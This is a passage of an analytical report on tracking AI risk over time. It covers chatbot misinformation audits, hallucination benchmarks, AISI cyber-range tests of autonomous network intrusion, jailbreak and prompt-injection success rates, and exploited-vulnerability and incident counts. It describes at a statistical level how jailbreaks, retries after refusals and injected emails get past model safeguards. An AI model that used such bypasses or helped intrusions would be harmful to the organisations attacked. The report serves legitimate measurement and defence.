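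Even the second row may exaggerate how much the chatbots got worse. In 2024 they presumably refused the hardest questions, so the 69 prompts per 100 that they did answer were probably easier than average. Refusals then fell by 31 per 100 prompts, while false answers rose by 17 and corrections by 14. The numbers would be the same if the chatbots had handled those 69 prompts as before and gotten a little over half of the other 31 wrong.

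NewsGuard blames web search, which let chatbots answer questions about current events but also exposed them to propaganda sites. This explanation is plausible in general, but it doesn't fit Perplexity, which was built around web search from the start. Perplexity corrected every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 14 out of 30 a year later.

### August 2024 was a low baseline

NewsGuard ran the audit every month for its first year, so we can compare more than two rounds. The table shows eleven monthly rounds that used the standard method, with percentages rounded. The last column shows the percentage of answered prompts that got a false answer.

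| Round | False | No answer | Corrected | False, if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% | 33% |
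| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

August 2024 ties for the lowest false share in the table, and August 2025 has the second highest. The audit began in July 2024, so the natural one-year comparison is with July 2025. Between those two months, the false share fell from 30% to 20%, and among answered prompts it halved.

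The false share averaged 26% over the six rounds of 2024 and 29% over the five rounds of 2025. Because the rounds vary so much, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 12. Among answered prompts, the average false share fell slightly, from 34% to 31%. Refusals and corrections changed more clearly, with refusals falling from 24% to 8% and corrections rising from 50% to 63%.

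Two more rounds from this period don't belong in the table because differences in their test design would look like changes in the failure rate. In January 2025, NewsGuard tested chatbots in seven languages and found that they failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, counting refusals as failures. In May 2025, NewsGuard used only claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, and reported a 24% failure rate.

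By 2026 the audit had become quarterly. NewsGuard reported a false share of "more than 28%" for January 2026, close to the average of earlier rounds and well below the 35% of August 2025. Its public page for the May 2026 round gives no rate, but people can get the report by filling in a form. The page names ChatGPT-5.2, as in January, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 in between, so it is unclear which version the May round tested. There seems to have been no public round since.

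NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in these numbers, because it now sells its own chatbot. On the product's promotional page, NewsGuard cites "more than a year of monthly reviews" and then says that the leading models spread false claims "on average 35% of the time". That is the average across chatbots in one month, while the average over the eleven rounds above is 27%. The commercial interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit, though it doesn't make the audit wrong.

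### Ten claims are a small sample

Chance has the largest effect on results for individual chatbots. In August 2025, Google's Gemini repeated a false claim in 5 of its 30 answers, or 17%. The 95% interval for its true rate runs from roughly 7% to 34%. Axios reported that Gemini's rate had risen from 7% to 17% in a year, or from 2 answers to 5. If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about one time in five.

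That calculation wrongly treats the 30 answers as independent. Three of them are about the same claim, so a chatbot that finds a convincing but false article about it may well get all three wrong. The real interval is therefore wider.

The problem is worse for the average over all chatbots, because they search the same web and the same false claim can reach many of them at once. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), NewsGuard's report on June 2025, describes a rumour that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during its war with Israel. The British newspaper *The Telegraph* and an Australian news site had both carried the story, and six of the eleven chatbots repeated it as fact when asked about it directly. In August 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated a made-up quotation from a Moldovan politician. A round that includes several claims like these will have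 a high share of false answers regardless of how reliable the chatbots are.

Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of answers, m is the number of answers about each claim, and ρ measures how alike answers about the same claim are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other answers, and 1 if they are all the same. NewsGuard's rounds give a rough estimate of ρ. If the 300 answers were independent, the false share would typically vary by about 2.6 percentage points between rounds by chance. In the table it varies by about 7 points. If the choice of claims accounts for all of the extra variation, ρ is about 0.2.

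With 30 answers per claim, 300 answers then provide only as much information as about 44 independent ones. The 35% for August 2025 has a margin of error of 14 points either way, and a gap of 17 points between two rounds would arise by chance roughly 7% of the time. These figures probably overstate the uncertainty a little, since some of the variation must come from real changes in the chatbots. But the share of false answers also rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, nearly as much as the yearly rise that made the headlines, and ten chatbots seem unlikely to have got that much worse in a month.

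More answers per claim would hardly help. Thirty claims with ten answers each would make the same 300 answers worth about 107 independent ones.

### The news changes along with the chatbots

Even with a larger sample of claims, a change in the false share can come from the chatbots, the news or both, because NewsGuard picks new claims for each round. NewsGuard itself often cites the news as the reason. It attributed the good result of September 2024 to false claims that had been widely debunked, and the bad one of June 2025 to a surge of breaking stories. When the rate fell in July 2025, NewsGuard suggested that the month had had fewer fast-moving events.

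The amount of propaganda changes too. NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles published by the Pravda network in 2024, and 6.3 million published by a Russian operation in 2025. By its count, each pushed 207 false claims. A chatbot could get better at judging sources and still repeat more falsehoods because there are more bad sources.

Asking the same questions every time ensures that a change in the answers doesn't come from a new choice of claims. KFF, a US health policy organisation, did this on a small scale, putting the same 11 false health claims to three chatbots in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. However, chatbots get better at handling old claims as corrections accumulate online and in training data, so a fixed list tends to show improvement even if they are no better at handling new rumours. For this reason, NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, and warns that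 anyone who repeats its prompts weeks later will probably get different answers.

Corrections don't reliably solve the problem, though. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims it was investigating, and got misinformation both before and after it published its articles on those claims.

### The NPR test of July 2026

A newer test involving NewsGuard is separate from its series. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the US public radio network NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to the six most commonly used chatbots in the US. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

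The 35% and 25% failure rates come from different tests, so they don't show that the rate fell. The NPR test had no malign prompts, which probably made it easier, and it left out Pi and Perplexity, the two worst performers of August 2025. Some of its narratives were also seven months old, so fact-checkers had had time to respond to them.

The scoring was also different. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. All other answers, including "muddled" ones, counted as failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

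Sampling error would make the comparison uncertain in any case. If answers about the same narrative are as similar to each other as they were in NewsGuard's rounds, the NPR result has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. That range includes both the 28% from January 2026 and the 35% from August 2025.

The NPR test is most useful for its comparison with search engines. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex and counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is lenient, since one good link is enough to pass. For this comparison, NPR counted a chatbot as failing only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries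 debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared.

The answer depends on what chatbots are compared with. The evidence is inconclusive on whether they give more false answers than they did in 2024. They seem to do somewhat better than the search pages people previously used for such questions, at least on state propaganda in English. A recurring audit could also run each round's claims through search engines. If both failed more often in a given month, that month's news would be the more likely cause, whereas if only the chatbots did, something in them would probably have changed.

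Google objected that the test queries are "rare" and don't represent normal use. It added that many of the failed answers gave useful context and links. The first point is fair, because a failure rate on questions about propaganda can't be applied to all questions. But that doesn't make the rate wrong for people who do ask about propaganda, and Google gave no figure for how many people do.

The companies' reactions also complicate any repeat of the test. Google had already updated some of the answers, and the queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary. If NPR asked the same questions again next year, the results would partly reflect those changes.

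### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a different kind of false answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It tests what a model remembers from training, and whether it admits when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the "hallucination rate" as

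wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of holding back, out of the questions it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026, it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). In October 2026, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Carbon's rate was only 4% at medium effort, so anyone tracking these rates has to record the effort setting as well as the model.

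A model with a high guessing rate can still give mostly correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score, 67, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. It gets 79% right, so it must get about 12% wrong. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% of questions it fails on, and that share is its guessing rate. A model that knew 40% of the answers and guessed wrongly on 30% of the rest would have a guessing rate of only 30%, but it would get more questions wrong, 18%.

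The guessing rate and NewsGuard's broader fail rate treat refusals in opposite ways. If a developer made a chatbot say "I don't know" more often, its guessing rate would fall but its fail rate might rise. Each treatment makes sense for some questions. Declining to answer is often the best response on an obscure point of tax law, but a user who asks about a rumour spreading online is better off with a correction.

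Artificial Analysis does handle one problem of long series, changes to the questions, better than NewsGuard. In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores dropped. It published the old and new scores side by side and explained that the models hadn't got worse. It also keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, the public and private scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models have memorised the public questions.

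This makes the test a fairly good way to compare models over time. When Artificial Analysis announced the first version in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best model now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one, on a harder set of questions. But the questions are about established facts, so the improvement may not extend to new rumours.

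### Academic audits

NewsGuard describes its audit as the only recurring one focused on provably false claims about the news. Academic studies use larger samples over much shorter periods. The most careful recent example is Mirac Suzgun and James Zou's audit, described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). On each of 14 days in February 2026, they wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting by six regional BBC services and put them to six chatbots, collecting 12,600 answers.

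The best chatbots answered over 90% of questions correctly, although the average in Hindi was 79%. Suzgun and Zou then changed a detail in some of the questions so that each had a subtly false premise. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions now scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4).

These results come from the same products in the same month, so a small change in wording can change the result far more than any trend in NewsGuard's series. A monitor therefore has to keep the mix of prompts fixed, and ideally report each style separately. The audit also supports the idea that search is the weak point. In over 70% of the errors, the chatbot either failed to find relevant material or answered from a different source on a similar topic. When it found the right article, it nearly always gave the right answer.

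The study lasted two weeks, which is too short to show a trend. Its method, with daily questions from the same news service and thousands of answers, would be a good basis for a series if somebody repeated it every few months. However, the multiple-choice format overstates the chatbots' accuracy, which fell by 16–17% when they had to answer in their own words.

### False answers and public harm

These tests estimate something like the harm rate in the risk formula, but only for chosen prompts. They don't measure severity or exposure, such as how many people see false answers.

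Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users and one in 1,000 asks each week about a false claim that is currently spreading. If 18% of its answers to these questions were false, it would give 144,000 false answers a week, and at 35% it would give 280,000. If the number of people asking had also grown fivefold while the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%, the number of false answers would have risen almost tenfold. If the number of people asking had halved instead, the number of false answers would have hardly changed. The company could count these questions in its own traffic, but an outside auditor can't.

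Surveys give a rough idea of exposure. Suzgun and Zou cite figures showing that about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes. About half of the US adults who do so have come across information they believed was inaccurate. This doesn't measure harm, because people who were fooled wouldn't have known they had anything to report.

It is even harder to establish whether people believe the answers. Someone who asks a leading question may already believe the claim, in which case a false answer reinforces an existing mistake. Answers to malign prompts cause harm only if the propagandist publishes the text and others read it.

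Chatbots gave 17 more false answers per 100 of NewsGuard's prompts in August 2025 than a year earlier, but also 14 more corrections. If a correction changes as many minds as a falsehood does, the two increases nearly cancel out. If people mostly ask about rumours they already half believe, the corrections could easily matter more. To find out, researchers would need to measure what people believe before and after they ask a chatbot about a rumour, and repeat the studies as the chatbots change.

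## How is security risk tracked over time?

Claims that AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous rest on four kinds of measurement. Capability tests measure what a model can do for an attacker. Robustness tests measure how often attacks on a deployed system succeed, such as how often a jailbreak gets a chatbot to help with a crime. Threat reports describe people whom developers have caught misusing their models, but don't show how often criminals try to misuse them. Counts of exploited software flaws come closest to measuring damage. In 2026, capability rose very fast, while OpenAI's newest models got better at refusing harmful requests. Estimates of the rise in exploited flaws range from about 12% to nearly 100%.

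### What models can do for an attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its hardest tests are "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

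| Reported | Model | Network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| By June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

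With ten attempts per model, small differences are weak evidence that one model is better. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. AISI also counts the steps a model completes, which is more informative when few attempts succeed. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a coarser score for the same range that groups the steps into nine milestones.

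Zero Energy, which AISI built with help from the security firm SpecterOps, is a much harder target. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but planted none in Zero Energy, so the models had to discover their own (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. One further GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an infrastructure fault.

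AISI took five months to design, build and secure the cyber range Zero Energy, which was beaten the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that the first figure is the time to build a test and the second is the time to pass it, although some headlines compared the two.

Results from the two networks don't form a single series. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is, and it has not published results for Mythos Preview on it. To join the two scales, AISI would need to run the same models on both. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded every time on Zero Energy, so the success rate can't rise any further, but cost and time can still show progress. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of $429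 and 42.6 hours per success for GPT-6 Astra, and $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median cost of a successful attack therefore fell by 61%.

### Why the December result is not a real-world success rate

AISI warns in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. A score of 12 out of 12 therefore doesn't mean that anyone with a ChatGPT account can break into any company. Zorz and Thesis9 list other conditions that matter.

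| Test condition | Compared with attacking a real company |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Easier |
| Automated protection ran, but nobody watched for intruders or responded | Easier |
| A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network | Easier |
| One Windows protection for stored credentials was off | Easier |
| The models had no internet access and no human help | Probably harder |
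| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search |

The router mistake gave the models a starting position that real attackers would have to work to reach. The models still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively began with a foothold. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

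The absence of defenders may matter even more. The median run lasted 15 hours, much of it spent on experiments, which would give a security team time to notice the attack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of test networks published in June, included defences, and the agents tested there set off decoy systems and left warning signs. Those agents were older than either Astra model, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how the Astra models would behave. A test that counts alarms as well as successes would be a better guide to real attacks.

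Suppose a criminal has a version of the model that never refuses, gains a foothold in one company in five, and escapes notice in 30% of those. Even if the model always succeeds from there, only 6% of the attacks work. But 100 attempts at $168 each would cost less than $17,000 and compromise about six companies. A modest success rate can therefore cause a lot of harm when attempts are cheap, which the exposure term in the risk formula accounts for.

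AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models could do better with better software around them, a bigger budget or a human helper. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is probably how criminals more often use them.

### How fast capability is growing

For a longer series, AISI uses a set of smaller tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single program. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models over time:

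H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, but it predicted the next models poorly: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out well above the curve.

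Other estimates broadly agree. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research found that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, measured at a 50% success rate.

AISI keeps its results comparable by capping every model at 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task. The cap understates what newer models can do, since they benefit most from longer runs. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens. But without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so the tests can no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

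Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests into one index. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch AI attributed sceptics' claims that the two models were equally good partly to tests on which both had nearly reached the top score, and partly to an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Anyone who tracks capability by product name alone would miss such differences between versions.

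The index mostly measures exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws published by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the June total at around 1,500. But Anthropic was also giving selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their own software with the model, and more searching will find more flaws even if the searcher is no more skilled.

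The software project curl offers a partial check, because its developers had used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl, one of the world's most heavily checked programs, has few flaws left to find.

Successive models are easiest to compare when they take the same test and none scores close to the maximum. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study done with OpenAI, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But such a test doesn't stay useful for long. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the Italian company noze, reports that the model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the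 previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen some of the older ones in training. Either way, a developer who kept using only the old version could not measure any further improvement.

### How well deployed systems resist attack

A more capable model is less useful to criminals if it refuses to help them. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell by almost four-fifths.

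Two measurements by the developer are weak evidence of a trend, and they cover only the model's refusals, not the whole product. OpenAI also monitors accounts and makes the model more cautious with users it considers high-risk, so the product may resist attack better than the model alone. But attackers don't pick jailbreaks at random from OpenAI's list, so their attacks may succeed more often than those in OpenAI's tests.

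Suppose a test set contains K attacks, and attack k succeeds with probability s_k. The test reports the average, but an attacker who knows which one works best gets the maximum:

- reported success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K
- success rate of an informed attacker = the largest s_k

Suppose a test uses a fixed set of 200 jailbreaks, of which 17 always work and the other 183 never do. The measured success rate is 8.5%, but an attacker who knows which ones work succeeds every time. If the developer blocks 15 of the 17 and attackers invent five new ones that aren't in the test, the measured rate falls to 1%, but informed attackers still succeed every time. Blocking the 15 may make attacks harder to develop, but the test can't measure how much of that benefit the new jailbreaks have offset.

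Retrying has a similar effect. If each request instead has an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries eight times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent, but retrying does work on some models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

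For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest attacking software. The old jailbreaks show whether an update has reintroduced a fixed vulnerability, and the new attacks better indicate current resistance. But if the attacking software improves between rounds, an unchanged success rate could hide an improvement in the defence. Running the previous version of the software alongside the new one would help, as would reporting how much time or money each needed for its first success. An increase from one hour to 20 would be meaningful even if the attacker always succeeded eventually.

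Prompt injection needs a separate rate because the attack comes from material the agent reads, not from its user. Suppose a company's agent reads 100,000 outside emails a month, 10 of them contain an injection, and 5% of injections work. The company should expect one successful attack every two months. If criminals notice the agent and send 1,000 injections a month instead, the expected number rises to 50 a month. A monthly robustness test would show no change, because each injection is still 5% likely to work.

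To find how often GPT-6 Astra can break into a network with its safeguards on, somebody would have to run the whole attack under those conditions and let the attacker adapt. Combining AISI's capability results with OpenAI's refusal rate to get 8.5% would be wrong, because a long attack involves many requests, a lot of them indistinguishable from ordinary security work, and OpenAI's figure is an average over a particular set of jailbreaks.

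### How often people try

Developers are in the best position to count attempts at misuse because they have access to users' conversations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports about people they have caught using their models for crime, espionage or propaganda. The reports typically describe what each person or group was doing, how a model helped, and how the company responded, such as by closing the accounts.

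Such cases are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, and they can warn other companies what to look for. They are much less useful for showing whether it is becoming more common. The number of cases in a report depends on at least three things:

published cases = attempts × share detected × share written up

Published cases of AI misuse can increase even when attempts decrease. Bengio and colleagues raised this difficulty about the growing number of accounts of AI in cyberattacks. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups try to misuse a model in one quarter. The developer detects 2% of them and reports half of those, so it publishes 10 cases. The next quarter, only 800 groups try, but the developer has improved its detection and catches 4%. It again reports half, so it publishes 16 cases. Published cases have risen by 60%, while attempts have fallen by 20%.

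Companies also choose which cases to write up, and presumably favour those that are new or instructive. A hundred identical attempts at routine fraud may appear as one case or not at all. What counts as a case also varies, from one person with one account to a state-backed group with hundreds of accounts. No developer can report on criminals who have moved to an open-weight model.

A developer could publish a rate instead of a list. For example, it could grade a random sample of users' requests for signs of criminal intent, whether or not the model complied, and report the result every month with the number of conversations sampled. Williams and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT are similar, but they count harmful replies rather than requests, so the count falls when refusals improve, even if just as many people are seeking help with crimes.

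A method ecologists use to count animals could help estimate the total number of organised abusive groups, including undetected ones. Suppose automated detection finds 200 groups and outside tips identify 50, with 20 groups on both lists. Automated detection has then caught 20 of the 50 groups known from tips, or 40%. If it catches other groups at the same rate, there are about 200 / 0.4 = 500 in all. That assumption is weak because groups skilled enough to avoid one kind of detection probably avoid the other as well, so 500 is more likely to be too low than too high. Even so, a rough total with its assumptions stated would be more useful for following a trend than a few anecdotes.

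Official forecasts don't provide a way to track security risk either. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools will give more groups the means to break into systems by 2027. This forecast gives the likelihood that misuse will spread, but not how much there is now or how much more to expect. It will therefore be hard to say afterwards whether the growth was larger or smaller than the NCSC expected.

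### How much damage follows

A reported software flaw normally gets an entry, known as a CVE, in a public catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck believes AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase, and says the share of these flaws that attackers exploit is stable at about 1.4%.

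If the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same while the total number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. For example, 1.4% of 48,150 is 674, and 1.4% of 97,664 is 1,367.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* shows that the share of flaws exploited fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, when 495 flaws were exploited for the first time. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* counted 884 for all of 2025, or about 1.8% of that year's entries. The count for the first half of 2026 was only 12% higher than half of the 2025 total.

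Most of this year's flaws were recorded after June. If the 495 exploited flaws in the first half were 1.4% of entries, there were about 35,000 entries in that period and some 65,000 more between July and mid-November. For the share to have stayed at 1.4%, attackers must have started exploiting about 200 flaws a month, up from about 80. That is possible, but the 1.4% quoted in November may just be the first-half figure. If attackers had kept to their earlier pace, the total by mid-November would be about 870 instead of 1,400. Exploited flaws have therefore risen by between 13% and 83% compared with the same part of 2025, assuming that year's were spread evenly.

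Other counts are inconclusive. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Talos, Cisco's security research unit, found the 37% rise using the US government's list of exploited flaws. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google put the rise in exploitation at almost 100%.

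| Source of the count | What it counts | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Talos | Published flaws | +105% |
| Talos, from the US government's list | Exploited flaws | +37% |
| Google | Exploitation | almost +100% |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against half of 2025's total | Exploited flaws | +12% |

The lists cover different periods and use different standards of proof. According to the security firm Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, the US government's list gained 82 flaws in the first half of 2026 and Flashpoint's gained 239. VulnCheck's list gained 495 in the same period. Comparing one list's total for last year with another's for this year could therefore show a sixfold rise or fall even if nothing had changed.

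The share of flaws exploited is also misleading during a surge in publications. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws first exploited in a period by the number published in it, but exploitation often comes months after publication. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. When publications suddenly double, the share therefore falls for a while, even if the new flaws are as dangerous as the old ones. A better measure would track the flaws published in a given month and report how many had been exploited after 30, 90 and 180 days. VulnCheck's closest figure is fairly reassuring. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, which it describes as steady.

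Counting published attack code isn't a good substitute. Flashpoint found that such code exists for 19% of the flaws it recorded, a far larger share than attackers are known to exploit. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that when VulnCheck's researchers checked code posted online, the most common reason for rejecting an entry was that it contained no attack code. AI-written fakes are now common too, so the count could rise partly because convincing fakes have become easier to write.

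A rise in published flaws can be good news, because most of the flaws were already in the software and publication usually comes with a fix. Microsoft's monthly release covered about 100 flaws on average before June 2026 and 1,415 in October, and attackers were already exploiting only one of the 1,415. If the company's own searches find a flaw before criminals do, publishing it with a fix reduces the danger despite raising the count. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

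But a fix protects only those who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. The number of published flaws that an organisation has yet to fix is, on average,

unfixed flaws = new flaws per month × average months to fix each one

If the number of new flaws doubles and each takes 50% longer to fix, the backlog of unfixed flaws triples. Tenable, a security company that contributed data to Verizon's 2026 data breach report, says that organisations are taking longer to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit. More discovery therefore makes a well-run organisation safer but may leave a slow one worse off. The total number of published flaws is the same for both, so it does not show which organisations are becoming safer.

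Even a perfect count of exploited flaws would not measure losses. A flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000, and many attacks use stolen passwords rather than software flaws. Counts of serious attacks track losses more closely. "Highly significant" incidents in the UK rose by 50% in the NCSC's 2025 review, according to *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*. That figure covers cyberattacks whether or not they involved AI, and it predates Mythos Preview.

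## What do counts of AI incidents show?

AI incident databases try to cover every kind of harm, not just exploited software flaws. They collect reports of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, from robotaxi crashes to deepfake scams. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, for the AI Incident Database, a public collection that the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor. Its average rose from 92 incidents a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, with a peak of 435 in January 2026.

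People are recording more AI incidents. That doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous to use, because the count also rises when more people use AI or when journalists write more about it.

### How an event becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database relies on people who send in reports, mostly news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Human editors merge reports about the same event and check that it involves an alleged harm or near harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that risks that haven't yet led to such an event don't count as incidents, and the editors treat them separately as "issues".

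*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the OECD automates its monitor. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles.

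The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify about 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database. It doesn't collect incidents itself, so its rising totals are not independent evidence of a trend.

When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two collections in 2026, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in coverage, since the monitor includes news in many languages and the database draws more on English-language sources. The gap also varies by subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

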